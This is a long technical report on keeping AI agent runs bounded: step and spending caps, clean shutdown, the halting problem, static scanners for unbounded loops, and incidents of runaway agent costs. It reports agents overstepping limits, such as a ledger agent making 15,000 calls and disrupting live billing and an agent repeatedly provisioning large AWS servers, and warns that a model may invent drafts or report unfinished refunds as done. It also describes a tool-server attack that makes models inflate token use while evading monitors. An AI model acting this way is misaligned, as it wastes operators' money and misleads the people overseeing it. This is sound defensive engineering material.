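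Where possible, code should measure the remaining work directly. The invoice agent has 40 ledger entries to look up and 40 invoices to settle, each by saving a draft or finding that the customer has paid, so it starts with 80 items. If the orchestrator stops the run after five consecutive steps that do not reduce this number, each reduction takes at most five steps, and the work cannot last more than 400 steps, whatever the model outputs. This holds only if the number never rises, so the orchestrator should leave any invoices that arrive during the run for the next one.

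Many tasks have no such number. A programmer looking for the cause of a fault may rule out ten explanations before changing any code, and the count of passing tests stays the same during that time. A detector that stops a run after a short period without measured progress would end this work before it succeeded.

### Stopping too early

A run that stops too early is easy to miss because it uses few tokens and raises no error. Even a small chance of stopping early at each step can cut short many long runs. The invoice agent must produce a tool call in each of its first 81 steps. If it has a 0.5% chance of ending the run at each of those steps, only about 67% of runs (0.995⁸¹) reach the closing message.

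The 2026 studies described earlier give only indirect evidence of how common early stopping is. It may explain some of the skipped checks in the trials by Schabert and Peters and some of the invalid files that *NeuroPilot*'s agent reported as successes, but neither result separates it from other causes. *MCP-Atlas* counts it together with other mistakes.

The orchestrator can check for unfinished work before it ends a run. When the invoice agent responds without a tool call, the orchestrator's code compares the list of unpaid invoices with the saved drafts. If seven customers have no draft, the code adds their invoice numbers to the transcript and calls the model again. Listing the missing invoices is more useful than just telling the model to continue, which might lead it to revise drafts that are already correct.

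This check also needs a limit, perhaps two attempts. Some invoices may be impossible to settle because the customer disputes the amount, and the agent should be able to report that as a valid result. If the orchestrator accepts only forty completed drafts, the model may invent a draft to reach that number. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict similarly lets a run end without claiming success.

### Telling the model how much is left

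A hard limit works even if the transcript doesn't mention it, but if the transcript includes the remaining budget, the model can adapt its work to fit. Suppose the invoice agent has only 25 steps. If it looks up all the ledger entries first, it runs out of steps before saving a draft. If it lists the invoices and then handles them one at a time, it can save 11 drafts and still have a step for a closing message. Given the remaining budget, the model can also handle the largest debts first.

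The orchestrator has to supply the number, because the model keeps no counter between calls. It should add the number at the end of the transcript, for example after the latest tool result, to keep the cache usable.

Code in a LangGraph graph can check how many steps remain and take a different branch based on that number. This is more dependable than leaving the choice to the model. With three steps left, for instance, the code could remove every tool except the one that saves drafts. The model could then finish a reminder but not start another search. CrewAI leaves more to the model, which should try to give a good answer as it approaches the limit.

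A visible budget may also lead the model to stop early as the number shrinks, or it could lead the model to do unnecessary work to use the budget up. A developer should therefore compare completion and cost on the same tasks with and without the budget message. The developer still needs to enforce the budget in either case, since the model can ignore the number.

### When a person intervenes

A person can stop a run for reasons a counter can't track, such as a change of plan, but only if they are watching and the program shows enough for them to judge how the run is going. When a user runs a Claude Code goal from a script, the program prints only the final response by default, so a long run can look stuck even when it is making progress.

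Refusing a tool call does not necessarily end the run. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the refusal goes back to the model as a message, and the loop continues. In OpenAI's example, a reviewer rejects the deletion of a production database, and the message tells the model to ask for confirmation or propose something safer. The model might respond with another way to delete the same data. An interface should therefore offer "refuse this action" and "stop the run" as separate choices.

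Some problems need a person but do not need to end the run. Claude Code clears a goal after errors that the user must fix, such as an exhausted credit balance or a failed login. It pauses immediately at a usage limit, and after a dropped connection it retries up to three times before pausing. A paused run keeps its goal and can continue later, but it needs an expiry date. For example, if a manager approves a payment reminder three weeks late, the customer may already have paid.

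### Stopping cleanly

When someone stops the invoice agent, it may be in the middle of a model call, a bank request and a background search. Leaving the loop does not end any of these. A clean shutdown could proceed as follows:

```
1  block new model calls, tool calls and triggers
2  abandon model calls in progress
3  wait up to 60 seconds for tool calls in progress
4  stop child agents, then the processes they started
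5  complete or reverse half-finished operations
6  save the transcript, results and counters
7  report to a person
```

Line 1 has to come first, or a child agent could start new work while the orchestrator is stopping existing work. Abandoning a model call is usually harmless because the call changes nothing outside the transcript, though the provider may still charge for it. If the response was streaming, the orchestrator should discard any incomplete tool call.

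Tool calls need more care because closing the connection to the bank does not cancel a refund request the bank has already received. If no reply arrives within 60 seconds, the orchestrator should save the result as unknown and check it later with the same request key.

Child processes can outlive the program that started them. For example, a search script may keep running and writing files after its agent has stopped. The orchestrator therefore needs a list of every process it has started. It can first signal each process to stop, which gives the process time to save its work, and then force any that are still running to quit.

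Half-finished operations are harder to handle when they involve more than one system, because a database can usually reverse a group of its own changes but not a payment at the bank. If the agent has refunded a customer but not yet updated the ledger, it is better to finish the update before stopping. The developer can make this more reliable by putting both steps in one function that checks for a stop request only before it begins.

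In Microsoft's framework, the boundary between super-steps is a convenient place to stop a run because all parallel work has finished and the framework can save its state. But one slow task can delay the boundary, so waiting for it isn't always possible when a run must stop urgently.

A run that reaches its time limit also needs to clean up. If the operating system kills the orchestrator at its deadline, the cleanup code doesn't run. A developer can instead set two deadlines, one that blocks new steps and a later one that forces the run to end. The gap between them should be longer than the slowest tool's timeout plus the cleanup time.

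The final report should let a person take over without reading the whole transcript. For the invoice firm, it might state that the run reached its time limit with 18 drafts saved and 22 invoices left. It should also list any refund whose result is unknown, with a warning to check with the bank before retrying it. Code should take these facts from the saved records, because a model writing the summary could list a requested refund as completed.

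## Finding loops that have no limit

Hard limits protect a run only if they apply to every loop in it, and a large orchestrator can contain loops that its developers never noticed. No program can analyze the code of every possible orchestrator and correctly report whether its runs always end, but simpler tools can find many of the loops that lack a limit.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program stops or runs forever. Running the program can show that it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop a minute later. Alan Turing published a proof in 1937 that no program can solve this problem for every program and input.

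To see why, suppose that a function called `halts` could take any program and always return the right answer. Someone could then write this program:

```
def g():
    if halts(g): loop forever
    else:        stop
```

If `halts(g)` returns true, *g* runs forever. If it returns false, *g* stops. The answer is wrong either way, so no version of `halts` can always be right. A rigorous proof must also handle source code and inputs, but it relies on the same contradiction.

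### How a model in a loop can simulate any computer

Orchestrators are programs, so no test can tell for all of them whether they will stop. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a simple loop, like the invoice agent's ten-line orchestrator, doesn't make a system easier to predict if the system has unlimited memory outside the model.

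The proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. A fixed table of rules determines each action from the current symbol and the machine's state. Some Turing machines are universal, which means that they can run any program written on the tape. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, and wrote one prompt for each state. The orchestrator was a short loop, simplified here:

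```
1  repeat:
2      prompt = memory["op"]
3      if prompt is "halt": return
4      copy the current symbol into prompt
5      result = call_model(prompt)
6      apply the assignments in result to memory
```

The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, returned the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt. Simple pattern matching copied these values into memory. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model's output was correct each time. Since the model never receives any other input, the system simulates the machine correctly for any number of steps.

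A test that could determine whether this system stops, for any starting memory, could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. The system exits only at line 3, which it reaches only if the model's output has set the name of the next prompt to "halt". Whether an agent without a step limit stops depends on the model's output in the same way.

The demonstration failed with some other models, and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from prompts with an "else" branch. A critic could also object that the pattern matching did part of the computing. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed both the pattern matching and the separate memory. In their version, the model reads from the front of a long text and appends its output to the end. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed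 to simulate a universal machine this way. Some rules produce two symbols because the reading position moves forward one symbol at each step, so the unread text could never grow if every rule produced only one.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the computing power of such a system depends heavily on how the orchestrator manages the transcript. A system whose orchestrator relies on compaction has only a fixed amount of memory, while one whose orchestrator can run Python programs is universal whatever the model does. By that argument, the universality of a coding agent that can run arbitrary programs is weak evidence of what its model can do.

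*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model with fixed numerical precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its reasoning. A loop with memory and a few simple tools, however, can simulate any Turing machine. In the paper's experiment with three models, the loop was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than a single call on expressions with 30 operators, although it sometimes did worse on short ones. Unlimited repetition lets a system handle tasks of any length, but it also makes a general stopping test impossible.

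### What a developer can still guarantee

The problem is solvable in principle on real computers because their memory is finite. A deterministic system with finite memory either stops or returns to an exact earlier state and then repeats forever, so a test could wait for a repeated state. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 200,000, the number of possible full transcripts is a 1 followed by a million zeros. Most orchestrators also sample the model's output at random and use tools whose results change, so the same transcript can lead to a different next step. CrewAI's rule about five identical tool results is a rough, practical version of the repeated-state test.

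A counter gives a much simpler guarantee. If a loop starts a counter at 25, lowers it by one on every pass, never raises it and stops at zero, it ends after at most 25 passes, provided that each model call and tool call ends. The halting problem rules out a general test for whether any program ends, but it's still possible to prove that a particular program does.

Analysis tools can also judge many programs that have no obvious counter. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for such tools. A program counted as terminating only if it stopped for every possible value of its unknown inputs. When the researchers accepted an answer only if ten attempts agreed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, would have placed second and third. But when these models correctly predicted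 that a program could run forever, they gave a valid proof only about 41% of the time, and their predictions got worse as programs got longer. Such predictions can help find faults but cannot replace a limit.

The competition's definition of termination suits agents because a developer can treat every model response as an unknown input and require the run to end for any sequence of responses. A loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools fails this requirement, even if it has ended promptly in every observed run.

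### Bounded recursion

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, builds a step limit into a formal language for describing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which programs consist entirely of functions. In this notation a loop is a function that calls itself, which is known as recursion. Liu writes the agent loop as fixₙ, where *n* is the number of passes left. In slightly simplified form, two rules define it, with *e* as the body of the loop and *v* as its current input:

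fix₀ *e* *v* → *v*

fixₙ *e* *v* → *e* (fixₙ₋₁ *e*) *v*

Under the second rule, the body receives the input and a copy of the loop whose limit is one lower. If the model's output ends the task, the body returns a result without calling the copy. Otherwise, it calls the copy to continue. The first rule applies when no passes are left, and the loop then returns its input unchanged.

Liu proves that the loop ends after at most *n* passes, using the same reasoning as for a falling counter, and verifies the proof with the proof checker Coq. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends and that the body calls the copy at most once per pass. If the body could call it twice, a loop with a limit of 20 would still end, but it could take up to 1,048,575 passes (2²⁰ − 1).

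The limit also gives a maximum cost, which Liu calculates as the number of steps times the price of the most expensive call. In Liu's example, 20 steps at one cent each cost at most 20 cents. The last call is usually the most expensive because the transcript grows, so its price is usually the one to use.

Liu used the language to design a program that checks agents' configuration files, which list settings such as the model, the tools and the step limit. The program reports an error if a looping agent has no tool for ending its task and no other way to stop. If a step limit would end the run, the program gives only a warning. It also reports an error if a group of agents can exchange messages with no limit on turns and no message that ends the conversation.

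In a survey of 663 configurations on GitHub, Liu found six mechanisms for stopping a loop besides a dedicated tool. Liu treats them as equivalent because each ends the loop when it takes effect, but only some guarantee that the loop will end.

| Mechanism | Does it hold whatever the model outputs? |
|---|---|
| Cap on iterations (86 configurations) | Yes |
| Cap on rounds of conversation | Yes |
| End point in a workflow graph without cycles | Yes |
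| Phrase in the output that ends the conversation | No, the model may never produce it |
| Completion logic inside the framework | Depends on the framework |
| Turning off delegation to other agents | No, it closes only one way of continuing |

Liu then ran the checks on 835 configurations, of which 483 had no tool for ending the task. The framework handled stopping in 300 of these, and another 95 had a cap. The remaining 88 had no visible way to stop. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false alarms, but a manual review of 50 errors covered only other rules, such as those for missing prompts and step limits. Of those 50 errors, 27 were real and 23 were false alarms, often because developers had put the missing setting in Python code or an environment variable. When Liu extended the checker to read the Python code as well, it cleared 22 of the 23.

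### Searching code for repeated paths

Hou and colleagues searched Python code directly. They define an infinite agentic loop as a repeated path through model calls, tools, agents or workflow steps that has no effective termination condition and that incurs costs or makes stored text grow. Such a loop may end in nearly every run, but it counts as a fault because nothing guarantees that it will.

The tool IAL-Scan reads a project's code without running it and builds a graph whose points include loops, branching decisions, model calls, tool calls and updates that lengthen the transcript. An arrow from one point to another means the first can lead to the second, so a cycle in the graph is a path that can repeat. The tool also adds arrows for loops that a framework creates. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can make a loop by connecting two parts of a graph, without writing a loop in Python.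 IAL-Scan keeps the cycles that a run can reach and that contain a step that is costly or lengthens the transcript, then looks for a limit on each.

The web-search loop in Bisheng, mentioned earlier, looks roughly like this:

```
1  while finish_reason is empty or "tool_calls":
2      response = call_model(messages)
3      finish_reason = response.finish_reason
4      for tool_call in response.tool_calls:
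5          if tool_call is a web search:
6              add response and tool message to messages
7          else: leave the inner loop
8  return response
```

In the graph, arrows lead from the loop at line 1 to the model call at line 2, then to the update at line 6 and back to line 1. Another arrow leads out of the loop when `finish_reason` has a different value. IAL-Scan records this exit but does not count it as a limit, because it depends on the model's output. Line 7 isn't a limit either, because it exits only the inner loop. If the model requests some other tool, `finish_reason` is still "tool_calls", and the next call sends the same messages again.

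### When a limit covers a loop

Many unbounded loops have a limit nearby that does not apply to them. Suppose the invoice firm adds an evaluator that reads the finished reminders and sends the agent back to work if any of them is unsatisfactory:

```
1  feedback = ""
2  repeat:                                     # no limit
3      drafts = run_invoice_agent(feedback,
                                  max_steps=130)
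4      verdict, feedback = evaluate(drafts)
5      if verdict is "accept": return drafts
```

The agent has a cap of 130 steps, and the job takes 82. The count restarts from zero each time line 3 runs, so the cap limits the length of each attempt but not the number of attempts. If the evaluator requires every reminder to name the customer's accountant, and no tool can look that up, it will reject every attempt. After ten attempts, the agent has taken 820 steps and used about 71 million input tokens, without any attempt coming near the cap. Hou and colleagues give the same warning about an inner cap on an agent inside an outer evaluator loop.

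A cap of three attempts at line 2 would fix this. With both caps, the agent can take at most 3 × 130 = 390 steps.

A cap on an outer loop can also fail to limit a loop inside it. Bisheng's loop is inside a function that other code uses as if it made a single model call. An agent built on that function could have a cap of 25 steps and never finish the first step, because the orchestrator checks the step count only after the function returns.

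Error handling can also make a cap ineffective. If the invoice agent raises an error when it reaches its cap of 130 steps, and the surrounding code restarts the agent after any error, the agent will begin another attempt instead of stopping.

In general, a limit covers a loop if every pass uses up some of it, nothing in the loop resets it, and reaching it ends the loop. A developer can meet these conditions for many loops at once by counting calls inside the one function that contacts the model's provider. Every loop that includes a model call then draws on the same budget, including loops the developer doesn't know about. Loops that only call tools need a similar count. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply such budgets by default across the whole repeated path and report any cycle without one.

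### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories of agent software. Its graph analysis found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then read the relevant code and discarded the candidates that seemed harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had an effective limit somewhere the tool failed to recognise it, such as in a counter outside the loop body.

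| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations among agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

In a typical retry loop, LiteRAG asks a model for a plan until it can parse the response. It ignores parsing errors, so if the model keeps producing malformed plans, LiteRAG repeats the same request indefinitely. An example assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and calling the model again, so each failed attempt makes the next call longer. The researchers judged that 19 of the 68 loops could fill the context window in this way.

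They also tested whether a language model could find loops that have no limit without the graph analysis. Codex examined each of the 264 projects as a coding agent, and in a separate test GPT-5.5 read the Python files one at a time.

| Method | Alerts | Confirmed loops found, of 68 | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
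| GPT-5.5, file by file | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

The comparison favours IAL-Scan. The 68 loops are the ones it had already found, so it could not miss any of them. The researchers reviewed the extra alerts from the other two methods and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. Codex had only three minutes per project and ran out of time or failed on 75 projects. The file-by-file method read at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters of each. The difference in token use is still large. A newer model with more time would probably find more loops but cost more.

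IAL-Scan depends heavily on GPT-5.5. Turning off the check for limits raised the number of candidates only from 340 to 365, so the model did most of the narrowing. Its judgments varied across three runs on the same 340 candidates, in which it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. The total of 68 comes from the first run, which may also have discarded some real loops. The second run raised at least three alerts that were not among the original 74, and the third raised at least four. The study doesn't establish whether any of these were real.

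### Why the count is low

The confirmed loops affect 0.7% of the repositories, but others may also contain them. IAL-Scan covers only Python projects built with any of eight frameworks, and it has trouble with custom schedulers. The search for missed loops covered only the 264 projects in which the tool had already found a candidate, so nobody knows how many it missed in the other 6,285.

The figure also depends on what counts as a limit. IAL-Scan counts a loop as limited if the framework has a default cap or the limit comes from a configuration setting, even though a user could set that limit very high. It also excludes runs whose lack of progress shows only in the meaning of the text, such as when an agent keeps rewording the same search. A loop can therefore pass the scan and still waste many tokens before it stops.

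However, a confirmed finding shows only that the code allows unlimited repetition. Hou and colleagues did not measure how often these loops run long in practice, and some may never have run long. The low count is also plausible because many projects use a framework that already caps the loop.

Liu's 88 configurations without a visible way to stop make up 10.5% of that sample, about 15 times the share that Hou and colleagues found. The two figures are hard to compare because Liu counted individual configuration files and did not confirm the 88 by hand, while Hou and colleagues counted whole projects with a loop they had confirmed in the code. Neither figure reliably estimates how many agents in use could run without end.

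## What runs without limits have cost

The scans by Hou and colleagues and by Liu found loops that could run without end, but did not show what such loops cost when they do. Evidence on cost comes from a few public incidents and some experiments. Missing limits made several of these incidents expensive, though a loop was often only part of the cause.

### Four kinds of harm

A run that fails to stop can waste money, take up capacity that other work needs, repeat changes to outside systems and start more agents. Wasted money is the easiest to measure. Each further step adds the cost of sending the transcript again, and there may also be charges for searches, servers or data.

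A run without limits can use up capacity that others on the same account or server need. Suppose the invoice firm's provider allows it two million input tokens a minute, and a stuck agent sends a 200,000-token transcript every ten seconds. The agent uses 60% of the allowance, so when the firm's customer-service assistant gets busy, the provider starts to refuse the assistant's requests.

Repeated side effects can cost far more than the tokens that cause them. If an agent with a cap of 25 steps sends the same $200 refund at every step, the firm loses $4,800 on the 24 duplicates. The input for those 25 steps costs about 40 cents with caching at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, so a token budget would be unlikely to stop the run.

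Child agents multiply the other three harms, because each child has its own transcript, makes its own requests and can cause its own side effects. With *b* children per agent and *k* levels below the first, the total given earlier is

*S* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *bᵏ*

Multiplying both sides by *b* and subtracting the original line cancels every term except the first and last, which leaves *bS* − *S* = *bᵏ*⁺¹ − 1. The total is therefore

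*S* = (*bᵏ*⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1)

If each agent starts only one other, the formula doesn't apply and the total is simply *k* + 1.

| Children per agent | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 40 | 364 | 88,573 |
| 5 | 156 | 3,906 | 12,207,031 |

In a tree with five children per agent and five levels below the first agent, 3,125 of the 3,906 agents are on the bottom level. Stopping only the first agent would therefore leave nearly all the work running. If every agent takes 25 steps with the earlier example values, the tree uses about 2.8 billion input tokens, which cost around $1,560 with caching and $11,300 without.

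Real agents start varying numbers of children. If each starts *m* on average and nothing limits the depth, the expected total number of agents is 1/(1 − *m*) when *m* is below 1. An average of 0.9 gives ten agents, and 0.95 gives twenty. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite. A small prompt change that makes agents delegate slightly more often could raise *m* to 1 or above, even in a system that had behaved well in every earlier test.

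### The ledger agent

The clearest published example of a costly loop is in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) summarises the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had deployed an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger and had given it permission to read and change the company's billing databases.

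The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value, the marker that databases use for missing data. It called a tool to format the record, and the tool failed. Nothing then stopped the run or passed the record to a person. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other software) in under an hour. The run, which involved no attacker, led to about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

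These figures suggest that this was more than one simple loop. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second. A single loop that waited three seconds for each model response would need twelve and a half hours to make that many. Either many model calls ran in parallel, or a large share of the calls went to faster services. The average price of about $3.33 a call is also high, enough to pay for some 830,000 input tokens at the Opus 5.5 price without caching. Churchill's summary doesn't break down the bill, so the model's share is unclear.

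Retrying was probably useless, because a corrupted value doesn't repair itself. The orchestrator could have allowed three attempts, which cost $10 at the average price per call, then set the record aside for a person and moved on. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, proposes a cumulative budget and a rate limit that the orchestrator checks before each paid action. A limit that stopped the run at call 200 would have kept the bill below about $670.

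A spending limit might not have protected the transactions, though, because an agent that can change live billing records can do damage with its first wrong write. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. That restriction would have protected the records even if the loop had run for the full hour.

### The DN42 network scan

A loop, an oversized plan and a missing spending limit all contributed to the bill in the DN42 case. DN42 is a hobby network where people practise the routing technology of the internet. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, recounts the case from another user's viewpoint. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said its operator had set a deadline for the following week, when its Amazon Web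 Services (AWS) key would expire.

Users of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could do the job, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agent instead set up five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, which spread traffic among servers. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the whole system. About a day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30. It later reduced the bill to $1,894.

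Most of the bill probably came from the repeated setup, which involved a loop, rather than from the choice of servers, which did not. If the agent had chosen the servers in a single step and then stopped correctly, the operator would still have paid for five large machines. But if a server of that size rents for about $2 an hour, five of them cost $240 a day, a small fraction of the total. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, also attributes most of the cost to retries after failed deployments, but the article is weak support because it mistakes Lan Tian for the operator.

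Other people may have added to the cost. Lan Tian says DN42 users tried to waste the agent's AWS traffic and to lure it into a tarpit, a website that feeds models endless worthless text.

A cap on steps would have helped less than it seems, because servers keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Suppose an agent starts one copy of a system every hour for a day, and each copy costs $10 an hour. The first copy runs for 24 hours, the second for 23 and so on, for a total of 300 hours and $3,000. If someone stops the agent after 12 hours but leaves the servers on, the day still costs $2,220, only about a quarter less.

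A rule that blocks large servers would have prevented the oversized plan, and a fixed identifier for the deployment could have prevented the duplicates, just as a request key prevents a second refund. A limit on total spending would have capped the cost of both faults. InfoQ reports that the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better model might well have chosen a smaller server, but the operator would still have had no limit on spending.

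### Budgets, alerts and balances that refill

Many cloud customers have a budget that doesn't cap their spending. According to InfoQ, AWS's billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use, and its budget tool reads this delayed data. An alert or automatic action can therefore come after the money is spent. With that delay, the ledger agent could have finished its hour-long run and been idle for most of a day before the budget tool registered any of the spending.

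AWS records the start of a server or a model call within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on these events instead of on spending. It also recommends a separate account for each agent's work, with rules that deny access to expensive servers and unused models. These rules block spending before it happens, as the orchestrator's money limit described earlier does for model calls.

A provider's own cap can fail as well. Tom's Hardware reported on a Google Cloud customer named Davies who had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. An attacker found a forgotten public key, sent 60,000 requests and ran up a bill of about $18,000. According to Tech & Business, the account was upgraded when it crossed $1,000, which may have lifted the cap before the charges reached it. Google has since waived the bill. A runaway agent on the same account could have passed the cap in the same way.

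A prepaid balance is a true limit if the provider refuses requests once it is empty. Automatic refilling removes that limit, as the two rules show:

```
cap:     if spent + next_call > 1000: stop
refill:  if balance < next_call: charge card 1000, continue
```

Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that a weekend's work by a coding agent cost Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, $1,000. Jenkins had set up a balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, and he noticed the cost while directing the agent from his phone at dinner. Many of his employees had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

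Jenkins was taking part in the session and approving its direction. He blamed the waste partly on the agent's mistakes and partly on conversations that had drifted from what he wanted. The amount was small for a company of Maxio's size. The same automatic refill setting would be much more dangerous in an unattended run. At the ledger agent's rate of spending, the balance would have refilled about every 72 seconds. Limiting the number of refills per day would keep most of the convenience and restore a maximum on spending.

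### Tools that prolong a run

The ledger agent's loop was an accident, but someone who controls a tool can cause excessive use on purpose. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested this with tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They altered the text a server showed the model so that the model made many more calls, and wrote much longer ones, than the task needed. The server eventually returned the correct result, so the user still got the right answer.

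The researchers ran six models in a simulator on simple requests that each needed one tool. Mistral Large's output increased the most under attack, from an average of 87 tokens per request to 57,255, or 658 times as much. The smallest increase was about 65-fold. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of the tasks in one test set under attack, compared with 98.1% normally, while its average output rose from 260 tokens to 81,830. Checks on the final answer would therefore miss almost all of these runs, and the filters and monitors the researchers tried rarely flagged them.

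The ratios are so high partly because the normal requests were tiny. A coding job that already uses millions of tokens would probably not grow 658-fold. However, Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens. If a run produces 81,830 tokens in five equal calls and the orchestrator keeps them all in the transcript, the later calls also process a total of about 164,000 tokens of earlier output as input.

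The attack also took up shared capacity. Use of the memory that holds the models' key-value states peaked at 35% to 74%, and energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. A company that runs its own models would notice slower service for other users, even though it gets no bill from a provider.

The experiment shows why a limit on each call is not enough. No response could exceed 16,384 tokens, but *n* responses could still total *n* × 16,384. Even with an ordinary cap of 25 steps, a run could produce 409,600 output tokens, five times as many as Llama's average run under attack used, so the attack could succeed within both limits.

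A budget for the whole run works better if it reflects the size of the job. For a lookup that normally takes 260 output tokens, a developer could stop the run at ten times that number, which would have interrupted even the 65-fold increase early. But a tight budget also cuts off the occasional legitimate long request, so the orchestrator should pass those to a person instead of discarding them.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes this problem in its 2026 list for applications built on language models, as LLM06:2026, Unbounded Consumption. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry rose from tenth place to sixth, and its focus has shifted from attacks that make a system unavailable toward attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing but leave the victim with a large bill. An attacker might write a prompt that sets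 off a long computation, use a stolen key or tamper with a workflow.

The entry calls for cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers for agents. A circuit breaker is a rule that blocks further calls after repeated failures or abnormal use. Invicti adds that limiting the number of requests is no longer sufficient. This fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose runs could have reached their token totals in as few as four or five very long responses, but a simple request limit would have stopped the ledger agent early. OWASP's wording concentrates on attackers, but the same controls work for accidents.

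### Ordinary spending

A large bill is weak evidence of a runaway loop, because some people spend as much on purpose. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes 30 days in which Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of Codex at once. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. OpenAI paid the bill, which averages about $43,000 a day, or 17 cents a request. According to ITPro, OpenAI says some of its researchers use more than $7,000 worth of tokens every day, which is more than the DN42 operator's bill.

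The ledger agent differs from these cases mainly in how fast it spent money and how little it produced. It spent about as much in an hour as Steinberger's agents did in a day, at roughly 20 times the price per request, while working on a single faulty record. A developer looking for runaway runs should therefore track cost per finished piece of work as well as total cost.

Companies can also overspend without any loop. Lichtenberg relays reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving employees access without usage caps. Caps would have limited the spending in both cases, but neither report shows that a run failed to stop. Thousands of people who each use an agent sensibly can together exceed a budget based on chatbot use. Gartner, a research firm that Lichtenberg cites, estimates that agents can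 need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot exchange.

Theft is another common cause of sudden bills. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month until attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude, which led to a $14,000 charge in one day. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges have sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day. A step limit in the victim's orchestrator doesn't prevent this, because the thief makes calls with different software. Only a limit on the key or the account covers both theft and runaway agents.

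### What incident reports cannot show about frequency

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents run out of control, because a rate needs both the total number of runs and the number that failed, and companies rarely publish either. The published failures are also unrepresentative, since a loop that wastes $40 before it reaches a cap is unlikely to be reported. Most of Mandiant's report concerns attacks and defences, but Pogorelec's (2026) news article took its headline, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, from the ledger agent.

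Some large losses also go unnoticed. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Attackers used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. A model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no invoice to reveal the theft. An agent that wastes free credits or a flat-rate subscription could go unnoticed in the same way.

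OWASP has collected far more incidents, but its data can't be used to calculate a rate either. Its 2026 list draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases mostly record security flaws, so a company whose own agent wastes money has little reason to report it. The incident data also counts for only a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest. Unbounded Consumption's rise to sixth place therefore mainly reflects a change in expert opinion.

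A low count of incidents can even result from good defences. Practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, first, but the incident data alone would have left it out of OWASP's top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' hard work to prevent it. Default step caps may similarly keep many faulty agents out of the records on runaway costs.

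Surveys have a known number of respondents, but their questions are often too broad to isolate runaway loops. In a survey by the security company WitnessAI that Lichtenberg cites, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That figure combines overruns from heavy use, poor forecasts and higher prices with any caused by loops. The session archive from Relux Works is more useful because it includes ordinary sessions alongside the wasteful ones, but it covers only one firm.

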